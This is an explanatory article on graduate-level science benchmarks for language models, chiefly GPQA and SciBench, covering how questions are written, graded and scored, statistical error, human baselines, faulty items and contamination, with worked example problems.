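# Graduate-level science question benchmarks for language models: coverage of physics, chemistry and biology in GPQA, SciBench and their successors

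## What is a science question benchmark, and how does it produce a score?

A science question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking rule and reference answers, which its makers count as correct. Researchers use it to compare language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to text. They run each model on every question, mark the replies and publish the percentage that were right. Since 2023 the best-known benchmarks in the natural sciences have aimed at university level or above. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote, and SciBench consists of problems from college textbooks. Many more have followed. Tracing a single question through this process reveals most of the decisions behind the published percentage.

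### From a question to a mark

Suppose a physicist writes this for a new benchmark:

> A particle is in the ground state of a one-dimensional box with rigid walls. The right-hand wall suddenly moves outward, making the box three times as wide. What is the probability that an energy measurement finds the particle in the ground state of the wider box?

The solver calculates the overlap between the old and new ground states, 9/(8π), and squares it to get 81/(64π²), or about 0.128. The physicist records that as the reference answer.

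Most benchmarks require more than a question and an answer. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, and each contributor also had to supply a worked solution, a subject label, a name and an institution. The team tested every candidate question on several leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly, a practice called adversarial filtering. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the first scores on a benchmark low partly by design.

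The box question is expert-written, meaning that someone trained in the field wrote it for the benchmark. A textbook-derived question is one that the benchmark's makers took or adapted from published textbooks, problem sets or examinations. The difference matters mostly because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions, or close paraphrases of them, in a model's training data. Doubling the width of the box gives a standard exercise (the answer is about 0.360), and any large model's training data probably included a full solution to it. Tripling the width changes the answer but not the method, so a question written for a benchmark may be only partly original.

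The question is free response because the solver must produce the answer. A multiple-choice version would have the solver pick from a list, say 0.128, 0.360, 0.513 and 1. Each wrong option comes from a specific mistake. A solver gets 0.360 by recalling the result for a doubled box, 0.513 by assuming both walls move outward equally, and 1 by assuming the wall moves so slowly that the particle stays in its ground state. A writer could easily spoil the question by leaving out a word. Without "right-hand", 0.513 would be a defensible answer, and without "suddenly", so would 1.

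Either version is closed-ended, meaning that it has one definite final answer. Papers on these benchmarks use "open-ended" inconsistently. *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes its problems as "open-ended, free-response questions", yet nearly all the answers are single numbers. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also calls its 1,034 problems open-ended and supplies independently checked reference answers for them. Phan and colleagues prohibit open-ended questions, by which they mean questions without one verifiable answer, and 76% of their set is free response. "Free response" and "closed-ended" are less ambiguous terms, and a question can be both.

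After the model replies, the tester has to extract its answer from the text. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, requires replies on GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) to give the chosen letter in a fixed format, and gives no credit otherwise. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model from 2024, averaged 15% over 16 runs under that rule, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options, so it was failing at formatting as well as at science. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, avoided the problem in their benchmark, MMLU, by taking whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability.

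The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the answer is correct. For the box question, a program could compare numbers. Wang and colleagues accept anything within 5% of the reference value, here roughly 0.122 to 0.135. Comparing expressions is harder, since a program must recognize that (9/8π)² and 81/(64π²) are equal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the three kinds of grader. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Models can handle varied wording, but their verdicts can change from run to run and need checking against people. Human specialists set the standard but cost the most. Phan and colleagues used a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with instructions to allow for equivalent formats. For long answers, the grader may use a rubric,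 a list of separately scored points, as Wang and colleagues did for a small set of university examination papers.

When the grader marks a reply wrong, the model may not be at fault. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, sort the cases into three:

- **Model error:** the question and the reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the model's answer is right and the grader rejects it. In their example, the automatic grader of PHYBench, a physics set, gave zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same thing.
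- **Benchmark error:** the reference answer is wrong, or the question is ambiguous or lacks a necessary assumption. A box question without "right-hand" belongs here.

According to a rule of thumb in Anthropic's guide, a task is most likely broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

### From marks to a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Because a model's replies usually vary, many teams ask each question several times and report one of two summaries. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves the box question on three attempts out of four, the question scores 0.75 under mean@4 and 1 under pass@4.

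Pass@k is never lower than mean@k and is often much higher. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would average 50% on mean@4 and about 94% on pass@4. Random guessing among four options would score about 68% on pass@4, so the measure means little for multiple-choice questions. It is more informative for free-response questions, where lucky guesses are rare and a single correct answer suggests that the model can solve the problem.

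Any such score carries statistical noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, with one attempt at each and every answer marked right or wrong, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

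and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of p. Take a model that scores 80%. On 2,500 questions, the size of Humanity's Last Exam, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. On 500 questions it is 1.8. On 50 questions, which is all that CMT-Benchmark (a set on the theory of condensed matter) contains, it is 5.7, and the interval stretches from about 69% to 91%. A lead of a few points on a set that small is weak evidence of anything. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question on the same set, which usually narrows the uncertainty about the gap between them, since models tend to find the same questions hard.

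Repeated runs remove only part of the noise in a score. Miller splits that noise into two parts. One comes from the model's inconsistency on a given question, and making k attempts divides its variance by k. The other comes from which questions happened to be in the set, and more attempts don't reduce it. In his example, the difficulty of questions is spread evenly, from those the model never solves to those it always does. With 100 such questions, one attempt at each gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Four attempts lower it to 3.5 and sixteen to 3.1, but it can't fall below 2.9 however many attempts the model makes. Adding 300 questions, with one attempt at each, would lower it to 2.5. Treating four replies to each of 100 questions as 400 separate questions also gives 2.5, which understates the correct figure of 3.5.

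Whether the second part of the noise matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) analyzes 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and reports that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. More attempts are enough to measure benchmark accuracy, but most people who quote a score as evidence that a model is good at chemistry are relying on generalized accuracy.

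None of these formulas accounts for differences in how teams run the test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Both used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. Epoch AI attributes it to different settings and notes that developers often don't publish their prompts. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practice in this area as only beginning to emerge.

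### Levels of difficulty

Makers of benchmarks describe difficulty by the education a question presupposes. Five levels cover the sets in physics, chemistry and biology:

- **School:** the primary and secondary curriculum, up to and including university entrance examinations.
- **Undergraduate:** the courses of a first degree. SciBench belongs here.
- **Graduate course or qualifying examination:** material from master's and doctoral courses, including the examinations that doctoral students in the United States must pass before going on to research. Zhao and colleagues took their physics problems from these.
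- **Olympiad:** competition problems of the kind set for gifted secondary-school students. *OlympiadBench* (2024) is a bilingual collection of them, many with figures.
- **Research:** problems that specialists devise from the advanced parts of their own subfields, as in CMT-Benchmark or CritPt, a physics set that spans most frontier areas.

The list is not in order of difficulty. An olympiad problem may need less physics than a second-year course but far more ingenuity, and a graduate-level question may be easy for anyone who remembers one fact. The labels are also a poor guide to which questions models get wrong. When NIST estimated the difficulty of each GPQA Diamond question from the models' results, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. The writers may have misjudged how hard their questions were for people, or different questions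 may be hard for people and for models.

### What existed before GPQA and SciBench

MMLU was the standard test of academic knowledge for several years. Hendrycks and colleagues had students collect its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice material for the American graduate-school and medical licensing examinations. The questions cover 57 subjects, at levels from elementary to professional. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on subjects that need calculation, scoring 26% on college chemistry.

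The MMLU paper gives two human scores for comparison. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, which is a true human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate based on the results of top examination candidates and, where there was no data, educated guesses. By early 2025 leading models scored above 90%, and Phan and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a harder test. MMLU had reached saturation, the point at which the best models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them.

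*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, which was larger and easier. Its 21,208 multiple-choice questions came from elementary and high-school curricula, and nearly half included an image. GPT-3 already scored 75% when prompted to explain its answers.

JEEBench belongs with these two, although it dates from May 2023, shortly before SciBench. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) took 515 physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. They criticised ScienceQA for testing mainly factual knowledge. They also showed that older benchmarks left little room for improvement, since GPT-4 solved more than 80% of a sample of MMLU's high-school science and mathematics questions. On JEEBench, GPT-4 scored 31%, and 39% with the best prompting method they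 tried.

Wang and colleagues argued that SciBench was needed because ScienceQA covers only school subjects, and MMLU and JEEBench require only basic computation, such as addition, multiplication and exponentiation. They also argued that most existing benchmarks leave out problems with figures, and that multiple-choice questions let a model guess.

Some of these complaints are fairer than others. Those about ScienceQA's level and guessing on MMLU are clearly right, but MMLU did include college and professional questions, even if few of them required long calculations. The description fits JEEBench worst, because its mathematics problems include calculus and differential equations, and 219 of its 515 questions require a numerical answer with no options to choose from. SciBench added undergraduate content and heavier numerical work in physics and chemistry. GPQA, by contrast, kept the multiple-choice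 format.

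## What is GPQA, and what does it cover?

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues published it in 2023, when GPT-4 answered 39% of the questions correctly. By late 2026 the best models were getting about 96% on its hardest part. It has become one of the scores that developers quote most often when they release a model. Writers regularly apply its human comparison figures to the wrong questions.

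### Writing and checking the questions

The question writers were specialists in physics, chemistry or biology. For each question, they supplied one correct answer, three incorrect ones and an explanation. Two other specialists in the same field, who held or were pursuing doctorates, then answered it independently. Three skilled non-experts also answered it independently. They had doctorates in other sciences and could search the web freely.

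In practice, "Google-proof" means that an able scientist from another field usually can't find or work out the answer with half an hour of searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-experts spent over half an hour on each question on average and got 34% right. Blind guessing would give 25%, so after the usual correction for guessing they solved roughly one question in eight. The facts needed may all be online. *Infant Agent* (2024), a paper about an AI system that uses tools, lists web retrieval and writing code among the skills that the questions require.

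The collection comes as three sets, each inside the one before. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives their sizes:

- **Extended:** 546 questions.
- **Main:** 448 questions.
- **Diamond:** 198 questions, or 36% of the Extended set.

Most recent scores are for Diamond. According to the *GPQA Diamond* page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, Diamond includes only questions that the expert validators and at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

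Failure by non-experts is evidence that a question is hard, but non-experts also fail questions with wrong reference answers, so selecting for non-expert failure alone would favor faulty questions. Requiring experts to agree protects against this, because two experts who were guessing would both choose the reference answer only one time in sixteen. The protection is weaker when the experts share a misconception with the question writer, or when the wording is ambiguous and all three happen to read it the same way.

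### Matching the human scores to the sets

Sources cite four human scores for GPQA, which come from two different sets of questions. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, gives 74% for the whole set and 81.3% for the Diamond subset.

| Who answered | Conditions | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the field | As recorded | 65% | Whole collection |
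| Experts in the field | After discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect | 74% | Whole collection |
| Skilled non-experts | Unrestricted web access, over 30 minutes on average | 34% | Whole collection |
| Experts in the field | As recorded | 81.3% | Diamond |
| Nobody (random guessing) | Four options | 25% | Any |

Many pages, including *USA* and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, print the 65% expert and 34% non-expert accuracy figures beside the 198 Diamond questions. The 34% can't apply to Diamond, because if at most one non-expert in three answered each question correctly, their average can't exceed 33.3%. The 65% is wrong for Diamond too, and using it makes models look better against humans than they should, because it comes from questions chosen by a looser test of agreement.

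The 81.3% expert score on Diamond is probably too high, because the experts' answers helped to choose the questions. In an extreme case where all questions are equally difficult and each expert has a 65% chance of getting any one right, two experts would both succeed on about 42 questions in every 100. If the makers kept only those 42, the recorded expert score would be 100%, but a third expert would still get about 65% of them right. Real questions do differ in difficulty, and the ones that two experts got right are generally easier for other experts too, so a new expert would probably score above 65% on Diamond but below 81.3%.

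The same selection lowers the non-experts' score. If each had a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, keeping only the questions that at most one of three got right would give them a recorded score of about 20%, without making the questions any harder. The scores on Diamond therefore overstate the gap between experts and non-experts, because the selection also raises the experts' score.

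If both experts had to choose the reference answer for a question to enter Diamond, their recorded score on it would be 100%, but it is 81.3%. Two validators on each of 198 questions give 396 answers, of which 322 were right and 74 wrong. The simplest explanation is that the selection rule also counted some experts as agreeing when they had picked a different option and then accepted the writer's answer. Balachandran and colleagues' wording allows for this, since they describe Diamond as the questions where both experts *agree* on the problem and its answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues, like most others, write that both answered correctly. If the looser reading is right, one of the two experts first chose a wrong answer on up to 74 Diamond questions (37%), and "both experts got it right" overstates how reliable the set is.

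### Physics, chemistry and biology in the Diamond set

Balachandran and colleagues count 86 physics questions (43%), 93 chemistry questions (47%) and 19 biology questions (10%) in GPQA Diamond. Every question carries equal weight, so a model that got every biology question wrong and everything else right would score 90%.

Nineteen questions are too few to measure anything precisely. Take a model that gets 80% of the biology questions right, or as near to that as whole questions allow. The standard error is

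$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{19}} \approx 0.092$$

or about 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 62% to 98%. One biology question is worth more than 5 points of the biology score. The same accuracy in physics or chemistry has a standard error of about 4 points. That is enough to show a large difference between the two subjects but not a small one.

Each question also has a subfield label. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the version in the UK government's public library of model tests, lets a tester run only the questions from one science or one subfield, such as genetics or quantum mechanics. *Infant Agent* also mentions organic chemistry and astrophysics. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, give the best indication of the balance between subfields. They ran their answer-checking system on 65 Diamond questions from 11 subfields, of which 22 were organic chemistry, seven were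 general physics and seven were high-energy particle physics. If those 65 are typical, organic chemistry accounts for about a third of Diamond and most of its chemistry questions. Chemistry on GPQA would then mostly test following reactions and working out the structures of products, with much less physical or analytical chemistry.

The subfield labels help readers interpret the total score, but most subfields, like biology, have too few questions to be scored separately. The 198 questions cover at least 11 subfields, so the average subfield has at most 18 questions.

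### Why reasoning models did better in physics

In 2025 Balachandran and colleagues tested nine models five times each on Diamond. Five of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The best three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini, scored between 76% and 78% overall. All five reasoning models scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry and biology.

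A gap that size affects how to interpret the overall score. A model with 77% overall and a 25-point gap would score about 91% in physics and 66% in both chemistry and biology. The difference between physics and chemistry is more than four times its standard error of about 6 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The evidence for a difference between physics and biology is much weaker, because its standard error is about 11 points.

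Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many of the physics questions break down into several fairly simple mathematical steps, which these models had been trained to do. Chemistry and biology questions seem to depend more on knowledge, or on steps specific to the field, such as breaking down a reaction. The models wrote their longest answers to chemistry questions but still got more of them wrong, which Balachandran and colleagues interpret as a sign of struggling. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for instance by sorting the questions by how much mathematics they need.

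Saldivar and Slivinski's results are consistent with this. Their system rewrites a model's answer as a chain of small steps, each resting on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the question. Other models then check each step, and the system certifies the answer only if every step passes. It certified all seven of the general physics answers and five of the seven in particle physics, but only seven of the 22 in organic chemistry. The underlying model had answered 59 of the 65 questions correctly, so most of the answers the system refused to certify were correct, but their reasoning did not break into checkable steps. Organic chemistry arguments often rest on judgment about which of several reactions will dominate, which is harder to lay out line by line than a derivation.

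The highest-scoring models' lead in physics over chemistry has mostly closed, as their overall scores show. A model that scores 95% on Diamond misses about nine questions. If all nine were in chemistry, it would still score 90% there, so its lead in physics could be at most 10 points. The overall score is almost no guide to biology, where nine misses would mean a score of 53%.

In the Microsoft study, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, came within 3.5 points on pass@5 of the best reasoning model's average on single attempts. Random guessing would score 76% on pass@5, about what the best reasoning models averaged, so the comparison can't separate good reasoning from lucky guesses. Balachandran and colleagues nevertheless infer from it that even a conventional model is very likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's.

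### From 39% to 96%

Scores from different testers aren't strictly comparable. The table's middle rows come from Vals AI, which kept the longest consistent record, from GPT-3.5 (30.6%) to the models of August 2026. The table also includes the GPT-4 figure from 2023 and two later results, one from Artificial Analysis' page and one from an Epoch AI run listed on the *GPQA* page of LLM Reference, a site that collects scores from elsewhere.

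| Model | Released | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% | Zollicoffer and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | Vals AI |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |
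| Gemini 4 | 2026 | 96.4% | LLM Reference |

Most of the improvement took less than a year, between GPT-4o and o3, when the best score recorded by Vals AI rose by 34 points. The increase coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. o3 was the first OpenAI model in that record to pass the 81.3% that experts scored on Diamond. The way questions were selected inflates the expert figure, so models had probably overtaken a typical newly recruited expert earlier, perhaps around the time of o1. The comparison is with individual specialists answering in their own fields, and no person in the study took all three sciences.

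By September 2026 the benchmark was saturated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February, still held first place in Vals AI's record, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.2% and Grok 4.6 at 94.7%. For a score of 95% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about three points. Fifteen models from seven companies were within three points of the top score. Two of them, MiniMax-M3 at 92.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.4%, were only one or two questions apart, though their prices differ by a factor of more than 30. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Later expert-written sets, such as OpenAI's FrontierScience, have harder questions.

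GPQA can still distinguish between models at the lower end, including small or cheap ones. In the same record, Command R+ scored 31%, GPT-4o Mini 44% and Llama 4 Maverick 69%, and these gaps are much larger than the noise. A one-point lead between two leading models is too small to be meaningful.

### The questions that models still miss

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score of 95.45% corresponds to 189 correct answers out of 198. The other nine might be the hardest questions in the set, or they might be faulty. Two groups of researchers have looked for faulty Diamond questions, using quite different methods.

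Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, hired 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, to review all 198 questions. They were building a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, so the check on the questions was a by-product. GPT-4 first rewrote each question writer's explanation as numbered steps. A specialist then read the question and the rewritten solution, corrected the solution if necessary and reported any problems. Recchia and colleagues marked seven questions as unreliable because their specialists disagreed with the original writers. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had also doubted the answer.

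They kept the other 191 under the name GPQA Diamond Plus. In 143 cases the specialist was confident that the rewritten solution had no problems, in 45 the specialist revised or rewrote it, and in the remaining three the specialist vouched only that the rewriting had added no new errors. The 45 corrections were to GPT-4's drafts of the solutions and don't mean that the questions were faulty. The team also changed the answer options in 19 questions, usually to allow a convincing argument for a wrong answer, and slightly corrected the wording of seven, so scores on Diamond Plus and Diamond are not strictly comparable.

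Seven is 3.5% of the set. That could easily be an undercount, because the specialists could see the writer's argument, and it is easier to agree with a worked solution than to reach a different answer alone. It could also be too high, because a disagreement between two specialists doesn't show which of them is right.

The other check used no specialists at all. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks, including 165 of the Diamond questions, and looked for questions that stronger models got wrong more often than weaker ones did. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. The version they used gives the probability that a model with ability θ will choose the reference answer as

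$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The floor c is roughly the chance of guessing correctly. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model chooses the reference answer, which should be close to 1 for a sound question.

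Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d at 0, the curve slopes downward, meaning that better models agree with the reference answer less often. They flagged a question if the downward curve fit the answers better. A panel of strong models, whose verdicts GPT-5.4 combined, judged 81% of the flagged questions across the seven benchmarks to be mislabeled or a matter of taste. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of the verdicts that weren't a matter of taste went against the label.

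The method flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions, and only one of them was among the 200 most suspicious. If the flags had been spread at random across the seven benchmarks, Diamond would have received seven or eight, so its reference answers look about as reliable as the group's average. They look far more reliable than those in the worst part of one benchmark, where the method flagged 32% of the items. Only one of the six flagged questions is in physics. At least two are in biology, which is a lot for a subject with 19 questions.

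Land and Bikel count the six as false alarms because they assumed from the start that every GPQA reference answer was correct, as they lacked the expertise to judge the questions. They explain the pattern by suggesting that weak models guess on these questions while strong ones choose the same attractive wrong option, which is what a good GPQA question should provoke. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a wrong reference answer using the models' answers alone. A chemist, a biologist and an astrophysicist still need to check the six questions.

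LabIndex, a website that catalogs benchmarks, attributes a higher estimate to Epoch AI, that about 8% of Diamond questions, or some 16, may be invalid. Recent scores make that hard to accept if "invalid" means that the reference answer is wrong. A model that worked out the true answer to every question would miss all 16 and score 92%, yet the best models now score above 96%. Either fewer answers are wrong, or many of the invalid questions are just ambiguous and the models guess what the writer intended, or the models have picked up the reference answers elsewhere.

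It is unclear how many of the seven unreliable questions are among the nine that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed, so these counts don't show that almost nothing is left to solve. If the two lists were unrelated, they would be expected to share about a third of one question, but if faulty questions cause most of the misses, they could share all seven. Only a question-by-question comparison could tell. At most, we can say that a perfect score on Diamond would now be a worse sign than 97%, because it would require agreeing with the original writers on every question that other specialists dispute.

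### Self-reported scores and leaked questions

Anthropic's own score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ten points higher than Epoch AI's. Vals AI's score for the latest version of that model, 59.3%, lies between them. To check whether developers generally exaggerate their scores, Epoch AI took the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested from each of eight developers, and compared the developer's published GPQA Diamond score with its own. It counted a difference as significant if the two scores were more than 1.96 standard errors of Epoch AI's score apart, in either direction.

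| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences was significant. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare, which seems right for large exaggerations.

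The test would miss small exaggerations, though, because a developer would have had to overstate its score by four to six points to be caught. The standard error is also larger than this comparison needs, since most of it reflects the choice of questions and both sides used the same 198. Differences of a point or two may therefore be real. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. That could be due to luck or slightly better prompts. Epoch AI included only one model per developer, so the sample left out the Claude 3.5 Sonnet gap, which would easily have failed the test.

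Matching scores from Epoch AI and a model's developer are not evidence against contamination, because a model that had seen the questions in training would do equally well in both tests.

Researchers have tried, inconsistently, to keep GPQA questions out of training data. Epoch AI publishes logs of its runs on the hub it described in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), but blocks bots from the GPQA logs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a study of the inner workings of models, avoids even paraphrasing the questions. But Land and Bikel print the opening words of the six questions they flagged, along with the reference answers, and Vals AI's page includes several complete questions in its sample prompts. Each disclosure is small, but they can accumulate in training data as more papers use GPQA.

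Land and Bikel's work suggests a way to look for contamination without access to a model's training data. On tests of which of several replies is better, they found one model that agreed with 78% of the labels their method had flagged as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. They treat this as a reason to investigate, not proof, since a model can apply the same mistaken rule as the people who wrote the labels. The seven disputed questions in Diamond could be used in the same way. A model that could work out the science but had not been trained on the answers should agree with the later specialists on at least some of them. If it matched the original reference answer on all seven but got undisputed questions wrong, it would be reasonable to check whether those answers were in its training data.

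## What is SciBench, and what does it cover?

Wang and colleagues took SciBench's problems from ten university textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and the solver has to produce a number. GPQA instead uses new questions written by specialists and gives four options for each. SciBench first appeared in July 2023, and the final version, from 2024, has 869 problems.

Seven people collected the problems, each working through one or two of the books. They converted PDF files to text with character-recognition software and corrected the results by hand. Wang and colleagues wanted problems that weren't already online as plain text, to reduce the risk of contamination. Publishing the benchmark ended that protection, because SciBench's public code repository contains the problems as plain text.

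### Ten books and several totals

| Subject | Textbook | Author | Intermediate version | Final version | Of which with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | *Fundamentals of Physics* | Halliday | 153 | 142 | 61 |
| Physics | *Statistical Thermodynamics* | Engel | 84 | 83 | 0 |
| Physics | *Classical Dynamics of Particles and Systems* | Thornton | 58 | 66 | 3 |
| Chemistry | *Physical Chemistry* | Atkins | 126 | 122 | 1 |
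| Chemistry | *Physical Chemistry, Quanta, Matter, and Change* | Atkins | 61 | 59 | 2 |
| Chemistry | *Quantum Chemistry* | McQuarrie | 48 | 47 | 0 |
| Chemistry | *Quantum Chemistry* | Levine | 42 | 41 | 0 |
| Mathematics | *Calculus: Early Transcendentals* | Stewart | 61 | 161 | 109 |
| Mathematics | *Probability and Statistical Inference* | Hogg | 100 | 93 | 1 |
| Mathematics | *Elementary Differential Equations and Boundary Value Problems* | Boyce | 56 | 55 | 0 |
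| **Total** | | | **789** | **869** | **177** |

The final version has 291 problems in physics, 269 in chemistry and 309 in mathematics. Other totals in circulation are correct for particular versions or parts of the benchmark. The first version had 695 problems, all of them text. Wang and colleagues then added 94 with figures, for a total of 789. For the final version, they dropped a few problems from most of the source books and added 100 calculus problems, most of which have a figure.

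Without its 177 figure problems, SciBench has 692 problems, the size that *HiSciBench* (2025), a later science benchmark, reports for it. Of these, 112 come with worked solutions that testers can show a model as examples. Recent papers usually test on the other 580. The scores that Wang and colleagues published are consistent with 583 problems, which is the first version's 695 minus the same 112.

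### What the choice of books implies

All ten books are for undergraduates. One problem from the classical dynamics book is to find how close Halley's comet comes to the Sun, given its period of 76 years and its eccentricity of 0.967. A student who remembers Kepler's third law can solve it in two lines. The law puts the comet's average distance from the Sun at 76^(2/3), or about 17.9, times the Earth's, and multiplying by 1 − 0.967 gives 0.59 times the Earth's distance, or 8.8 × 10^10 meters.

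SciBench has no biology questions. Its chemistry questions are all physical or quantum chemistry, so a model could do well on them without knowing any organic reactions. In GPQA Diamond, most of the chemistry questions are probably organic. Chemistry scores on the two benchmarks therefore measure almost entirely different things, and a model that is strong on one could easily be weak on the other.

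SciBench's physics problems cover introductory physics, classical dynamics and thermodynamics. The thermodynamics book also covers solutions, electrochemical cells and reaction rates, which universities usually teach as physical chemistry, so counting all of it as physics slightly overstates the physics coverage. Without that book, physics would have 208 problems. Most of the quantum mechanics counts as chemistry because it comes from the books by McQuarrie, Levine and Atkins. Beyond what Halliday's introductory text includes, SciBench has no electromagnetism, solid-state physics, particle physics or relativity. Newer physics benchmarks drawn from textbooks go further, some up to the level of doctoral qualifying examinations.

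Mathematics makes up 36% of SciBench and 29% of its text-only part, so an average score partly reflects mathematics, on which models have usually done better than on physics. The text-only part also excludes the 61 of 142 problems from Halliday's book that have figures. As a result, commonly quoted scores mostly leave out mechanics problems that require reading a diagram.

### Marking a single number

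Wang and colleagues kept only problems whose answer is one number, so that a program could grade them. They converted each reference answer to a decimal, so √2/π became 0.450, and counted a model's answer as correct if it was within 5% of that value. They moved powers of ten into the unit. For an answer of 2.2 × 10^−31 m, the reference answer is 2.2 and the unit is "10^−31 m". They told the model that the problem specifies the unit and that its answer should leave the unit out.

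Their main example comes from Atkins. It asks for the ratio of a black body's energy output at 450 nm (blue) to its output at 700 nm (red), at 298 K, which is about room temperature. The Planck distribution gives

$$\frac{\rho(\lambda_1,T)}{\rho(\lambda_2,T)}=\left(\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\right)^5\times\frac{e^{hc/\lambda_2kT}-1}{e^{hc/\lambda_1kT}-1}$$

where λ₁ is the blue wavelength and λ₂ the red one. The first factor is (700/450)^5, or about 9.1. The exponents are about 107.3 for blue and 69.0 for red, so the second factor is about e^−38.3, or 2.3 × 10^−17. The product is 2.1 × 10^−16. The textbook gives 2.10 × 10^−16, so the program compares the model's number with 2.10 and accepts anything from 1.995 to 2.205. More precise constants give 2.08, which the tolerance comfortably allows.

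GPT-4 got this wrong in two ways. When told to reason step by step, it wrote down the correct formula but miscalculated the output at 450 nm as 1.23 × 10^−16, when it should be about 1.67 × 10^−31, and ended with a ratio of 4.39. When told to write a Python program instead, it inverted the two exponential terms. The program did the arithmetic correctly, but the wrong formula gives a ratio of 3.95 × 10^17. The paper prints this as 3.95 × 10^33, which is the same number in units of 10^−16. Neither answer is plausible, because each means that an object at room temperature gives off more blue light than red.

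The marking rule makes grading easy but doesn't suit every problem. One of the quantum chemistry problems is to find the bonding and antibonding molecular orbitals of ethene, which are two wave functions. The reference answer is 0.70710678, the coefficient 1/√2 that appears in both. A model could derive both orbitals correctly and still not give that number as its answer.
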